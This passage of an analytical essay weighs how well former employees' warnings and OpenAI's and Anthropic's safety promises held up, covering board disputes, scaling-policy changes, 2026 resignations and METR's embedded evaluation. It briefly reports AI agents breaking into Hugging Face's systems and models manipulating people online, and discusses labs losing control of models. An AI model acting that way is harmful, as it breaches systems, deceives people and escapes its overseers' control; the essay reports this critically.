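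Testimony in Musk's lawsuit has since strengthened the old board's factual claims. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had a pattern of misleading the board. She said he had told another director something untrue about her intentions towards Toner, and had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. McCauley was on one side of the dispute, so her testimony mostly repeats that side's account under oath. Taylor and Summers had answered the point about ChatGPT by saying that OpenAI released it as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That explains why Altman might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it doesn't contradict the claim that he didn't tell the board.

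Murati was not on the board that dismissed Altman. When lawyers asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Kahn's sources said she took part in the decisions to refuse the Superalignment team's requests for compute, so she was not an obvious ally of the safety researchers.

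Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, has changed his public position. Kahn recounts that when staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part. In 2026 he defended his role in court, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He was under pressure from colleagues when he expressed regret, and he had founded a competing lab by the time he withdrew it, so his actions before the dismissal are better evidence than either statement. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports his testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He had also assembled some 70 pages of Slack messages for the other directors.

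The outside review could have settled more of this if OpenAI had published it, but OODA Loop (2024) reported that the company released only a summary of the findings. Tech Brew, citing *The New Yorker*'s investigation, later reported that the review never produced a written report. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, and a person with direct knowledge called this an outright lie. The public therefore knows the findings only through a summary from a board that had already brought Altman back. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for not publishing more, such as legal confidentiality, but an outside investigation can't reassure people much if they can't see its evidence.

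The jury didn't resolve the dispute either. In May 2026 it rejected Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The judge had warned Musk's lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, so a juror could have believed everything Murati said and still found against Musk.

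The evidence now supports the old board's claim that Altman misled people. Whether it should have dismissed him is still a matter of judgement. WilmerHale found that the directors acted within their broad discretion, but also that they acted in haste, without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Toner and McCauley's pessimism about self-governance has held up better than their decision to dismiss Altman. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit kept 26% of the company. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit business was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He may be right, but pressure to raise money also makes it hard for a company to govern itself.

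### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its charter that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, put preserving this clause at the top of a list of safety demands when OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft. His notes from the time, which *The New Yorker* obtained, record that Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

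In June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning rapid progress towards superintelligence. This was arguably the situation OpenAI had written the clause for, but the company kept competing. OpenAI could answer that no rival had met the conditions. Because it judges for itself when they are met, it can keep competing indefinitely without formally breaking its promise.

### What people understood Anthropic to have promised

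Anthropic's early assurances were often private, which makes them harder to check. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only the second-best ones. In late 2025, the AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin published these accounts in a long, critical compilation. He added that another early investor, Nishad Singh, had formed the same impression.

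At first, Anthropic acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By its own account, it began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, announced that it outperformed its peers on most of the common tests, and wrote of pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities. Its models have often advanced the frontier since. People who invested or took jobs because they expected Anthropic to stay behind the leaders were mistaken.

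People dispute whether Anthropic broke a promise. When someone asked several Anthropic employees about this at a social event, some said that restraint had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's working priority a couple of years earlier. Samin produced no document in which Anthropic promised restraint. Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a promise, changed his mind later, or been deliberately vague with people whose support he needed.

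These explanations reflect very differently on Amodei's character, but the difference matters less to someone deciding how far to trust the next private reassurance. Under each explanation, intelligent people with direct access to him came away expecting something that didn't happen. The employees at the event agreed that the discrepancy was odd before the conversation moved on.

### Anthropic's commitments about pausing

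Written commitments are harder to misunderstand. The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger protections at each higher level. Anthropic said it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if necessary. Evan Hubinger wrote in March 2024 that Anthropic would write commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, and would build and release models only within those commitments.

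Samin compared later versions of Anthropic's policy with the original. The promise to plan for a pause had disappeared, and he found no mention of this in the company's announcements or lists of changes. Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.0, in October 2024, and acknowledged the removal only in the list of changes for version 2.1.

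In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed what those protections had to cover. They no longer had to stop theft by employees with any access to systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, thought this might significantly reduce security. The company later dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions even if nobody else did, a change Shaya Zarkesh attributed to competition.

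Anyone who relied on Anthropic to pause on its own was therefore relying on a promise that the company has since withdrawn. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, and a policy that nobody could revise would be a bad one. But Hubinger's assurance gave listeners less protection than it seemed to, because a company that promises to build models only within its own policy can keep that promise and still do almost anything by changing the policy first.

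Samin argued that if Anthropic were simply learning, it should sometimes become stricter, but that its leaders kept changing their minds in the direction that suited the company. If each of the four policy changes described above had been equally likely to tighten or loosen the policy, and all four were independent, the chance that all would loosen it would be 1 in 16. But they may all have followed from one discovery, such as that rivals would never pause, in which case the chance would be 1 in 2. Samin was also looking for weakened commitments, so he was less likely to report any that Anthropic had strengthened. A fairer test would compare every clause of the 2023 policy with the current policy.

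### Assurances that Anthropic kept, at least in part

Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 when it had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. In 2026 it held back Mythos from general release and worked with leading cybersecurity companies to repair the software flaws the model had found. Both decisions required some sacrifice from the company and were in line with what its staff had said it would do.

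Anthropic also kept its promise about non-disparagement agreements in at least one case. Sam McCandlish promised in 2024 that the company would no longer hold former staff to them where safety was concerned, and Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, confirmed that it had released him from his. McCandlish also said that some of the old agreements were unclear about whether people could mention them. Nanda said his had been "very explicit" that he could not, so McCandlish's description was wrong about at least one agreement.

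Anthropic's promise to warn the world is harder to assess. In 2023 it wrote that if AI turned out to be extremely difficult to make safe, its role would be to provide evidence of this and "sound the alarm", and that it should act as though this might be the case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In July 2025, Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the idea that people would have no way to control the technology. Samin thought this was hard to reconcile with the promise. By September 2026, however, Amodei and Altman were both advocating a slowdown because of safety concerns and past incidents, according to Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Samin's criticism was fair when he made it but would now need revising.

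Anthropic's record on regulation is also mixed. In 2024 it told California's legislature that it would support SB-1047, an AI safety bill, if legislators amended it. By Samin's count, they fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then wrote a mildly favourable letter to the governor without formally supporting the bill. Even so, Anthropic and xAI were the only frontier labs that seemed to find the bill acceptable. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the narrower SB-53.

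Reading the bill can settle some disputes about regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the fines in New York's proposed RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies". One of the bill's sponsors replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. A small company could in theory spend that much, but few people would consider a company with that budget small.

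### How Anthropic's staff answered the criticism

One reader suggested two explanations for the incidents Samin had collected. Anthropic's leaders might still be pursuing their mission in ways that look bad from outside, or they might have abandoned it and be using their private information to persuade staff that they hadn't. An employee replied that coordinated deception was extremely implausible, partly because Anthropic was full of people who had quit OpenAI over that kind of conduct. The employee thought it more likely that leaders meant well but held biased beliefs, reported some things selectively without feeling they were deceiving anyone, and sometimes failed to supervise staff who cared less about the mission.

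Samin agreed that this was closer to his view. The concession is serious because colleagues who would notice a conspiracy may not notice a bias they share, and people who left OpenAI in protest have a particular reason to believe that their new company is different. The employee asked critics to say which parts of the company were biased and whether the failures were big enough to make an individual's work there harmful. Those are good questions, but staff are better placed than critics to answer the first.

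Nanda's comments show the limits of an employee's knowledge. He thought it "totally plausible" that Anthropic's net impact was negative, as it could be for almost any important organisation in a complicated situation. He expected Anthropic to push for policies he liked more than any other lab would, but said that policy was not his area and that he had heard only bits of gossip about the company's work on it. Someone replied that many technical staff reason this way and end up deferring to the policy team, so nobody inside holds that team to account. Another reader, who had first asked Nanda about Anthropic's policy work, had heard from a surprising number of people at AI policy organisations that this work was mostly unhelpful.

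### Which kinds of claim have held up

The table sorts the main claims by type.

| Claim | Type | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leike: the safety team was short of compute | Fact | Confirmed |
| *A Right to Warn*: secrecy terms kept staff quiet | Fact | Confirmed at OpenAI |
| Toner and McCauley: Altman was not candid with the board | Fact | Supported by sworn testimony |
| McCandlish: some agreements were unclear about secrecy | Fact | Contradicted in at least one case |
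| Toner and McCauley: OpenAI's self-governance was failing | Prediction | Largely borne out |
| Saunders: AGI could plausibly arrive within three years | Prediction | Unresolved |
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for Superalignment | Promise | Far short when the team closed |
| Anthropic: no advancing of the frontier | Disputed promise | Contradicted by its releases |
| Anthropic: a pause even if rivals continue | Promise | Withdrawn |
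| Anthropic: stronger protections for riskier models | Promise | Kept, with one requirement narrowed |
| Leike: products came before safety | Verdict | Partly supported |
| Kokotajlo: leaders can't be trusted with AGI | Verdict | Unresolved |
| Taylor: Altman is the right leader for OpenAI | Verdict | Unresolved |

Former employees' reports of what had happened inside OpenAI were mostly accurate, which is a good reason to take the next such report seriously. The promises that OpenAI and Anthropic did not keep would have required them to give up scarce chips or fall behind rivals. The promises they kept required smaller sacrifices or also mattered to customers. When an employee says that their lab will make a large sacrifice, a listener should ask who could make the lab do it. Hubinger could describe Anthropic's policy sincerely without being able to stop the company from changing it.

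None of the confirmed claims is about net impact. Leike was right that his team lacked compute, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI sped up its rivals or whether a worse company would have taken its place. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's advice to trust people with good track records works best when the new question resembles the old ones. Leike's record is a much stronger reason to believe him about how a lab treats its safety researchers than about how Chinese developers would respond to a pause.

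### Why this record is unreliable

People remember warnings that came true. If former employees give 40 warnings, half of them accurate, and journalists later return to 80% of the accurate ones and 20% of the others, the public hears about 16 successes and 4 failures. The former employees then seem to be right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

Promises have the opposite problem, because the press rarely reports that a company did what it said it would do. If a lab makes 50 promises and keeps 45, and the press covers all five broken ones but only five of those it kept, the lab appears to have broken half its promises instead of a tenth. Someone could avoid this by choosing a document such as the 2023 scaling policy or OpenAI's charter and checking every commitment in it.

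Several people who left OpenAI also acquired a new stake by joining or founding competitors. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic, as Leike had. Sutskever and Murati each founded a competing company, and Amodei's is now OpenAI's chief rival. All of them may benefit if people distrust Altman. Their later testimony therefore deserves less weight than the records they made at the time, such as Sutskever's collection of messages and Amodei's notes, although both men were already in conflict with Altman by then. Kokotajlo didn't join a rival lab, and he had risked his equity to remain free to speak.

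Much of the evidence is also anonymous. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares, and Samin withheld the names of most of the people who gave him new information. Readers can't tell how many of these sources overlap, what they had at stake, or whether they saw the events themselves.

Finally, the record covers mainly two companies. Journalists have investigated OpenAI for years, its executives have testified under oath in a lawsuit, and people watch whether Anthropic keeps its public promises. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI barely appear. Their staff may have had less to complain about or less freedom to complain. If a lab never promised to pause, there is also no such promise to check against its later conduct.

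## What employees who left in 2026 said, and what those who stayed replied

People who left OpenAI in 2024 complained largely about things that had already happened, such as managers refusing requests for chips, and other witnesses could later confirm their accounts. Those who left OpenAI and Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026 worried mostly about what would happen next, and it is too early to tell whether they were right. But colleagues who stayed replied in public, so readers can compare the conclusions of people who had worked at the same companies and, in one case, on the same team.

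### Coxon's charge against both companies

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a post in which he predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

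The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but used the race argument to justify pressing ahead. He thought a private company should not start the last stretch towards superintelligence, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work, a month before Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier labs.

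Coxon's charge was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in overseeing its models.

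This is consistent with calling Anthropic irresponsible, but only if the race itself is the irresponsible act. Coxon's testimony favours the company on the internal question of whether it had already cut corners. His case against it depends on a forecast that competition will wear down its standards, and on the external question of whether its rivals are so dangerous that it has to stay ahead of them. He had doubts about that danger, and told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh, who had been at Anthropic for much longer, made a similar complaint in November.

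### How much Coxon had seen and what he gave up

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune credited him with three years "at the lab" in the headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but that figure covers both companies. Others put his time at Anthropic even lower. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Paddo cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most.

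Whichever figure is right, an employee who sees no scandal in a few months has learned little about the lab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab never compromises safety, while a careless one does so about once a year, at random times, and a given researcher would notice each time. Someone who spends four months at the careless lab has a 72% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is careful, hearing that a four-month employee saw no compromise should raise that to only 58%. The same report from someone who had been there for three and a half years should raise it to 97%.

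Bremmer's objection has less force against the rest of what Coxon said. Coxon had spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI, so his judgement of that company doesn't rest on a few weeks' experience. Few people have recently worked on the central task of training models at two rival labs, and those who have can compare how each talks about the other. It also doesn't take years inside Anthropic to notice that its staff justify their speed by pointing to competitors. A longer stay might not have taught him whether those competitors would do worse.

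Coxon's resignation also cost him money. Anthropic's staff had to stay for six months before their stock vested, and he left after four. The company was already preparing to list its shares, and if he had stayed two more months he would have owned some when it listed in November. Mills contrasted him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested.

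Without knowing how many shares Coxon gave up, it is hard to judge how strongly this sacrifice supports his sincerity, and the average holding at Anthropic is a poor guide for a recent employee. A newcomer also has fewer friends at the company and a reputation less tied to it. People tend to know more about a lab and have more to lose the longer they work there, so Coxon had less inside information about Anthropic than a veteran but also less incentive to think well of it.

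He still holds equity in OpenAI. If that had influenced him, he would probably have attacked Anthropic and spared OpenAI. Instead he accused both, and a ban on improving models would lower the value of both companies' shares. According to Stanciuc, he was leaving the industry altogether, so unlike several people who left OpenAI in 2024, he had no new lab to promote.

Some sceptics pointed to signs that Coxon had planned the publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. This shows that he wanted to be heard, as most people who resign in public do, but it has little bearing on whether he was right.

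A better reason for caution is that earlier alarms have been wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. One recalled story can't show how often such warnings fail, but anyone who counts Jan Leike's successful warnings as evidence should also count this failed one.

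### Hubinger's reply

The responses of Coxon's former colleagues surprised Newport more than the resignation did. Evan Hubinger endorsed the warning and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc took this to mean that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan. Hubinger's wording was a little weaker, since a company that is not clearly on track may still find one.

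The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. He can hold both opinions because nearly all of the danger he describes would come from systems not yet built. Coxon likewise worried more about what Anthropic would do later than about what he had seen it do. There is no sign that the two disagree about present safety practice, even though one resigned and the other stayed.

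The parts of Hubinger's reply deserve different weights. His admission that there is no plan could embarrass his employer and his own team, whose job is to find one, and he is about as well placed as anyone to know. He also believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but one would expect a loyal employee to believe that whether or not it was true. The belief is also compatible with almost any verdict on the company, since people can try their best at something they shouldn't be doing. His 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check, although he probably means it. Joe Benton, who used to report to him at Anthropic, vouched for his sincerity and noted that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models.

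Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, and Benton, who had just left, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it was a time for extreme caution, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that people at Google DeepMind also spoke up.

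Coxon's claim about his colleagues' private fears was at first second-hand, so listeners had to trust his memory and his choice of whom to quote. They no longer had to rely on him for that part once Hubinger and others stated their own fears under their own names. The replies did much less to confirm his charge of irresponsibility, since a colleague could call his account "broadly accurate" and accept his description of the danger but reject his conclusion.

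Anthropic's official statement was more conventional and referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This doesn't contradict Hubinger, since a company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still have no plan for superintelligence. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

Not every resignation draws this kind of response. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, warned in a letter quoted by Gizmodo that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises". Colleagues could hardly confirm or deny that. But Coxon made claims about what people at two named companies believed, and those people could say whether he had described them fairly.

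### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development on 12 September. The next day, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he also said that day that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long and needed to slow down. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

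Paddo compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's posts and found that Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon was open to a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon also did not want a private company to decide when to enter the endgame, but under Amodei's proposal Anthropic would choose its own pace and invite evaluators to watch.

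Months earlier, Amodei had objected to a few AI leaders, himself included, being in charge of the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He and Coxon share this worry too, but they disagree about what someone in that position should do until governments take over. Amodei would keep building, more slowly, and ask others to do the same. Coxon thinks roughly this reasoning produced the race.

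Five days after the resignation, paddo said that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The first claim is fair, since agreeing with a popular critic is easy and may even help a company that sells itself as the responsible one. But it was too early to say that nothing had changed. By November, Anthropic had delayed its next major training run, though Coxon's posts may have had nothing to do with that decision.

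### Why Benton moved to METR

Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he explained why, and he had announced his departure before Coxon resigned. Their decisions therefore look more independent than the dates of their public statements suggest, although Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to write sooner and at greater length. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he said he would soon join the evaluator METR.

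Benton's main argument was that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, whatever its staff would prefer, because falling behind is so damaging. He mentioned the hundreds of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic models that had manipulated people on the internet. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, but Benton thought this was partly luck. That view is notable from someone who worked on its safety team, because outsiders might otherwise assume that the difference in incidents shows how careful each company is.

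Benton was sympathetic to his former colleagues. He said many were terrified of the systems they were building and wanted to do right by the world. As they saw it, they could either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton did not deny that this dilemma was real, but he argued that people could change the conditions that create it.

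He thought that just holding AI progress at its present speed, instead of the much faster speed the companies want, could be a win. He was optimistic that people could build the technical means to do this, but he thought political will and legal protection were missing. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might be breaking antitrust law. He doubted that the political will would appear while nobody outside the companies could see how fast their systems were improving. A company could lose control of its models without the public finding out.

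This explains why he chose to work for an evaluator. He wanted companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI and to follow stricter rules for reporting accidents and near misses. He also wanted minimum standards for their safety frameworks and independent assessors to check compliance. Benton has an interest in this argument, since METR becomes more important if people accept it. But he appears to have taken the job because he believed the argument, and readers can judge it without trusting him.

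Benton never says the world would be better without Anthropic. His essay is compatible with thinking that the company does more good than harm, and that he could do more good by making all the labs easier to inspect.

### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson's complaint was more about daily practice. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) puts the number of launches at 12 and his time at the company at three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought frontier labs needed the rigour of a nuclear power plant. A week later he repeated to NPR that the company's "culture is broken"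 (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson's main argument was about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

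Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a product whose failures are small and reversible. Developers learn from real users about problems that laboratory tests would have missed, and a company that released nothing until it was perfect might discover all its mistakes at once. The method stops working when a single failure can do irreparable damage. Nuclear engineers, for example, cannot rely on a series of meltdowns to show them which safeguards to add. So the disagreement between Robinson and his former employer is about how close AI systems are to the point where trial and error stops working, and the nuclear comparison assumes that they are close.

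OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection, because a company that learns by trial and error would also strengthen its safeguards after each failure. OpenAI could have given a better answer by listing launches it had delayed or cancelled before anything went wrong. The News International reported that OpenAI was pausing training at the time. This is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, though it would be stronger if the company paused as a precaution than if an incident forced it to.

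It is hard to think of a better witness than Robinson on whether launches leave enough time for safety work. His job was to describe each launch in writing, and he covered twelve in at most three and a half years, or one every three or four months. Unlike Coxon, he called himself one of the longest-serving employees at his company, so Bremmer's objection doesn't apply to him. His account resembles Leike's from 2024. The two are not fully independent, since Robinson had surely read Leike's, but he had watched more than two further years of launches by the time he gave his own.

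Staff who remain at OpenAI may have reasons to say less. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for them, but they could still make colleagues slower to support Robinson in public.

### Where the leavers and stayers agree

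| Person | Position | Main worry | Remedy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Both labs are racing to self-improving AI | Possibly a temporary ban on improving capabilities | Leaving the industry |
| Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Competition makes every lab neglect safety | Slower progress and independent checks | Moved to METR |
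| Robinson | Led OpenAI's launch safety reports | Launches leave too little room for care | Rigour like a nuclear plant's | Left OpenAI |
| Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | No plan yet for aligning superintelligence | None given in the reply | Stayed |
| Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Capabilities will outrun alignment | Slower progress without a halt | Stayed |

Coxon, Benton and Hubinger, the three from Anthropic who discussed extinction at length, all regard it as a real possibility within years. None of them accuses ordinary colleagues of bad faith. Coxon, who was trying to alarm people, conceded that he had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic, and Hubinger, who was defending the company's efforts, conceded that it had no plan. These two concessions are more reliable than anything else in the exchange because each was awkward for the speaker's own position.

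The agreement between leavers and stayers about the danger is weaker evidence than it seems. Money and loyalty bias the two groups in different directions, so neither can explain why they agree. But colleagues may share a mistaken view of how AI will develop, and those who resign will still hold it. Robinson's complaint about launches depends less on such a view, because he was describing how his employer worked.

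Coxon disagrees with Hubinger and Amodei mostly about the race argument, and more inside information might not resolve that disagreement. Suppose two colleagues agree that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if their lab stays in the race. One expects less careful rivals to take its place if it stops, which would raise the chance to 22%. The other expects the rivals to feel less hurried, which would lower it to 18%. They would still disagree about whether to stop even if both had read every internal document, because they disagree about how people at other labs would respond.

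When thoughtful people who know a lab well disagree about it, an outsider has some reason to doubt that inside information settles the verdict, since it would probably have persuaded more of them if it did. But these people did not have the same information. Amodei attends meetings that Coxon never heard about. Benton and Hubinger had the most similar information, since they worked together on safety, but it isn't clear that they disagree about Anthropic. A few resignations also don't show that staff are evenly divided, since most have neither left nor said anything in public.

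### Role, temperament and stake

People's jobs may explain some of the difference in what they did. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if he believed that AI was advancing too fast, resigning was a direct way to stop contributing to that. Hubinger could believe the same and stay, because the company would lose safety research if he left. Benton's choice fits this pattern, as he changed employers but continued to work on safety. Listeners will therefore often be wrong if they infer from someone's decision to leave or stay whether that person thinks the lab should exist.

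Temperament and moral outlook also matter. In the dilemma Benton described, one person may be unable to bear taking part in something that could kill everyone, even if a replacement would do the same work, while another may feel worse about walking away from a danger they might have reduced. More facts about the lab wouldn't change either person's mind, because they disagree about how much responsibility people bear for harm that would happen anyway.

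If stakes explain the split instead, inside information might point clearly to one verdict, and the people who resist it would be those with the most to lose. Coxon, who had no vested Anthropic stock, and Amodei, who has an enormous amount, are on the sides this theory predicts. Robinson fits less well. After three and a half years he had presumably earned a good deal of OpenAI equity, which still gives him an interest in the company's success, yet he criticised it. Leaving may also have been easier for him than for someone still waiting for shares to vest.

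Financial stakes cannot easily explain everything the stayers said. Weeks before a public offering, Hubinger announced that Anthropic had no plan for its most dangerous product, which an employee who cared only about the share price would not have done. But Hubinger could still be biased about the race argument, so this candour is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is right to continue than it is that the danger is real.

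A lab could learn more by comparing the dates on which staff resign with the dates on which their shares vest. If money were holding worried people back, resignations over safety would tend to come just after a vesting date. Coxon left two months before his, but one resignation is too few to establish a pattern. Even a clear pattern would show only that money affects when people act on their doubts. To find out whether it also affects the doubts themselves, the lab could survey staff anonymously a few months before their shares vest and again afterwards, asking what they expect rivals to do if the lab stops.

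## Outside evaluators with access to internal data

A lab that surveyed its own staff in this way would still be reporting on itself. An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but gets access to a lab's internal data and staff to assess it. They can see much of what employees see without owning the lab's shares or drawing its salary. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to give several organisations access on roughly these terms. One was METR, the nonprofit that Joe Benton left Anthropic to join. In November it published a long assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

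### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its own results. Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. The company's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

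Anthropic made a real concession when it gave up its veto over METR's reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms, which let Anthropic block METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a lab has a veto, readers of a favourable review can't tell whether the lab suppressed less favourable ones, so even a favourable review is stronger evidence without the veto.

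OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Both labs have therefore given up much of their control over evaluators' conclusions but still control much of the evidence.

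Anthropic's conditions for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR had announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could do without a fee.

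### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. Bot Mutiny reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists measures of the main stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

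Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have clear instructions and answers that somebody can grade. METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

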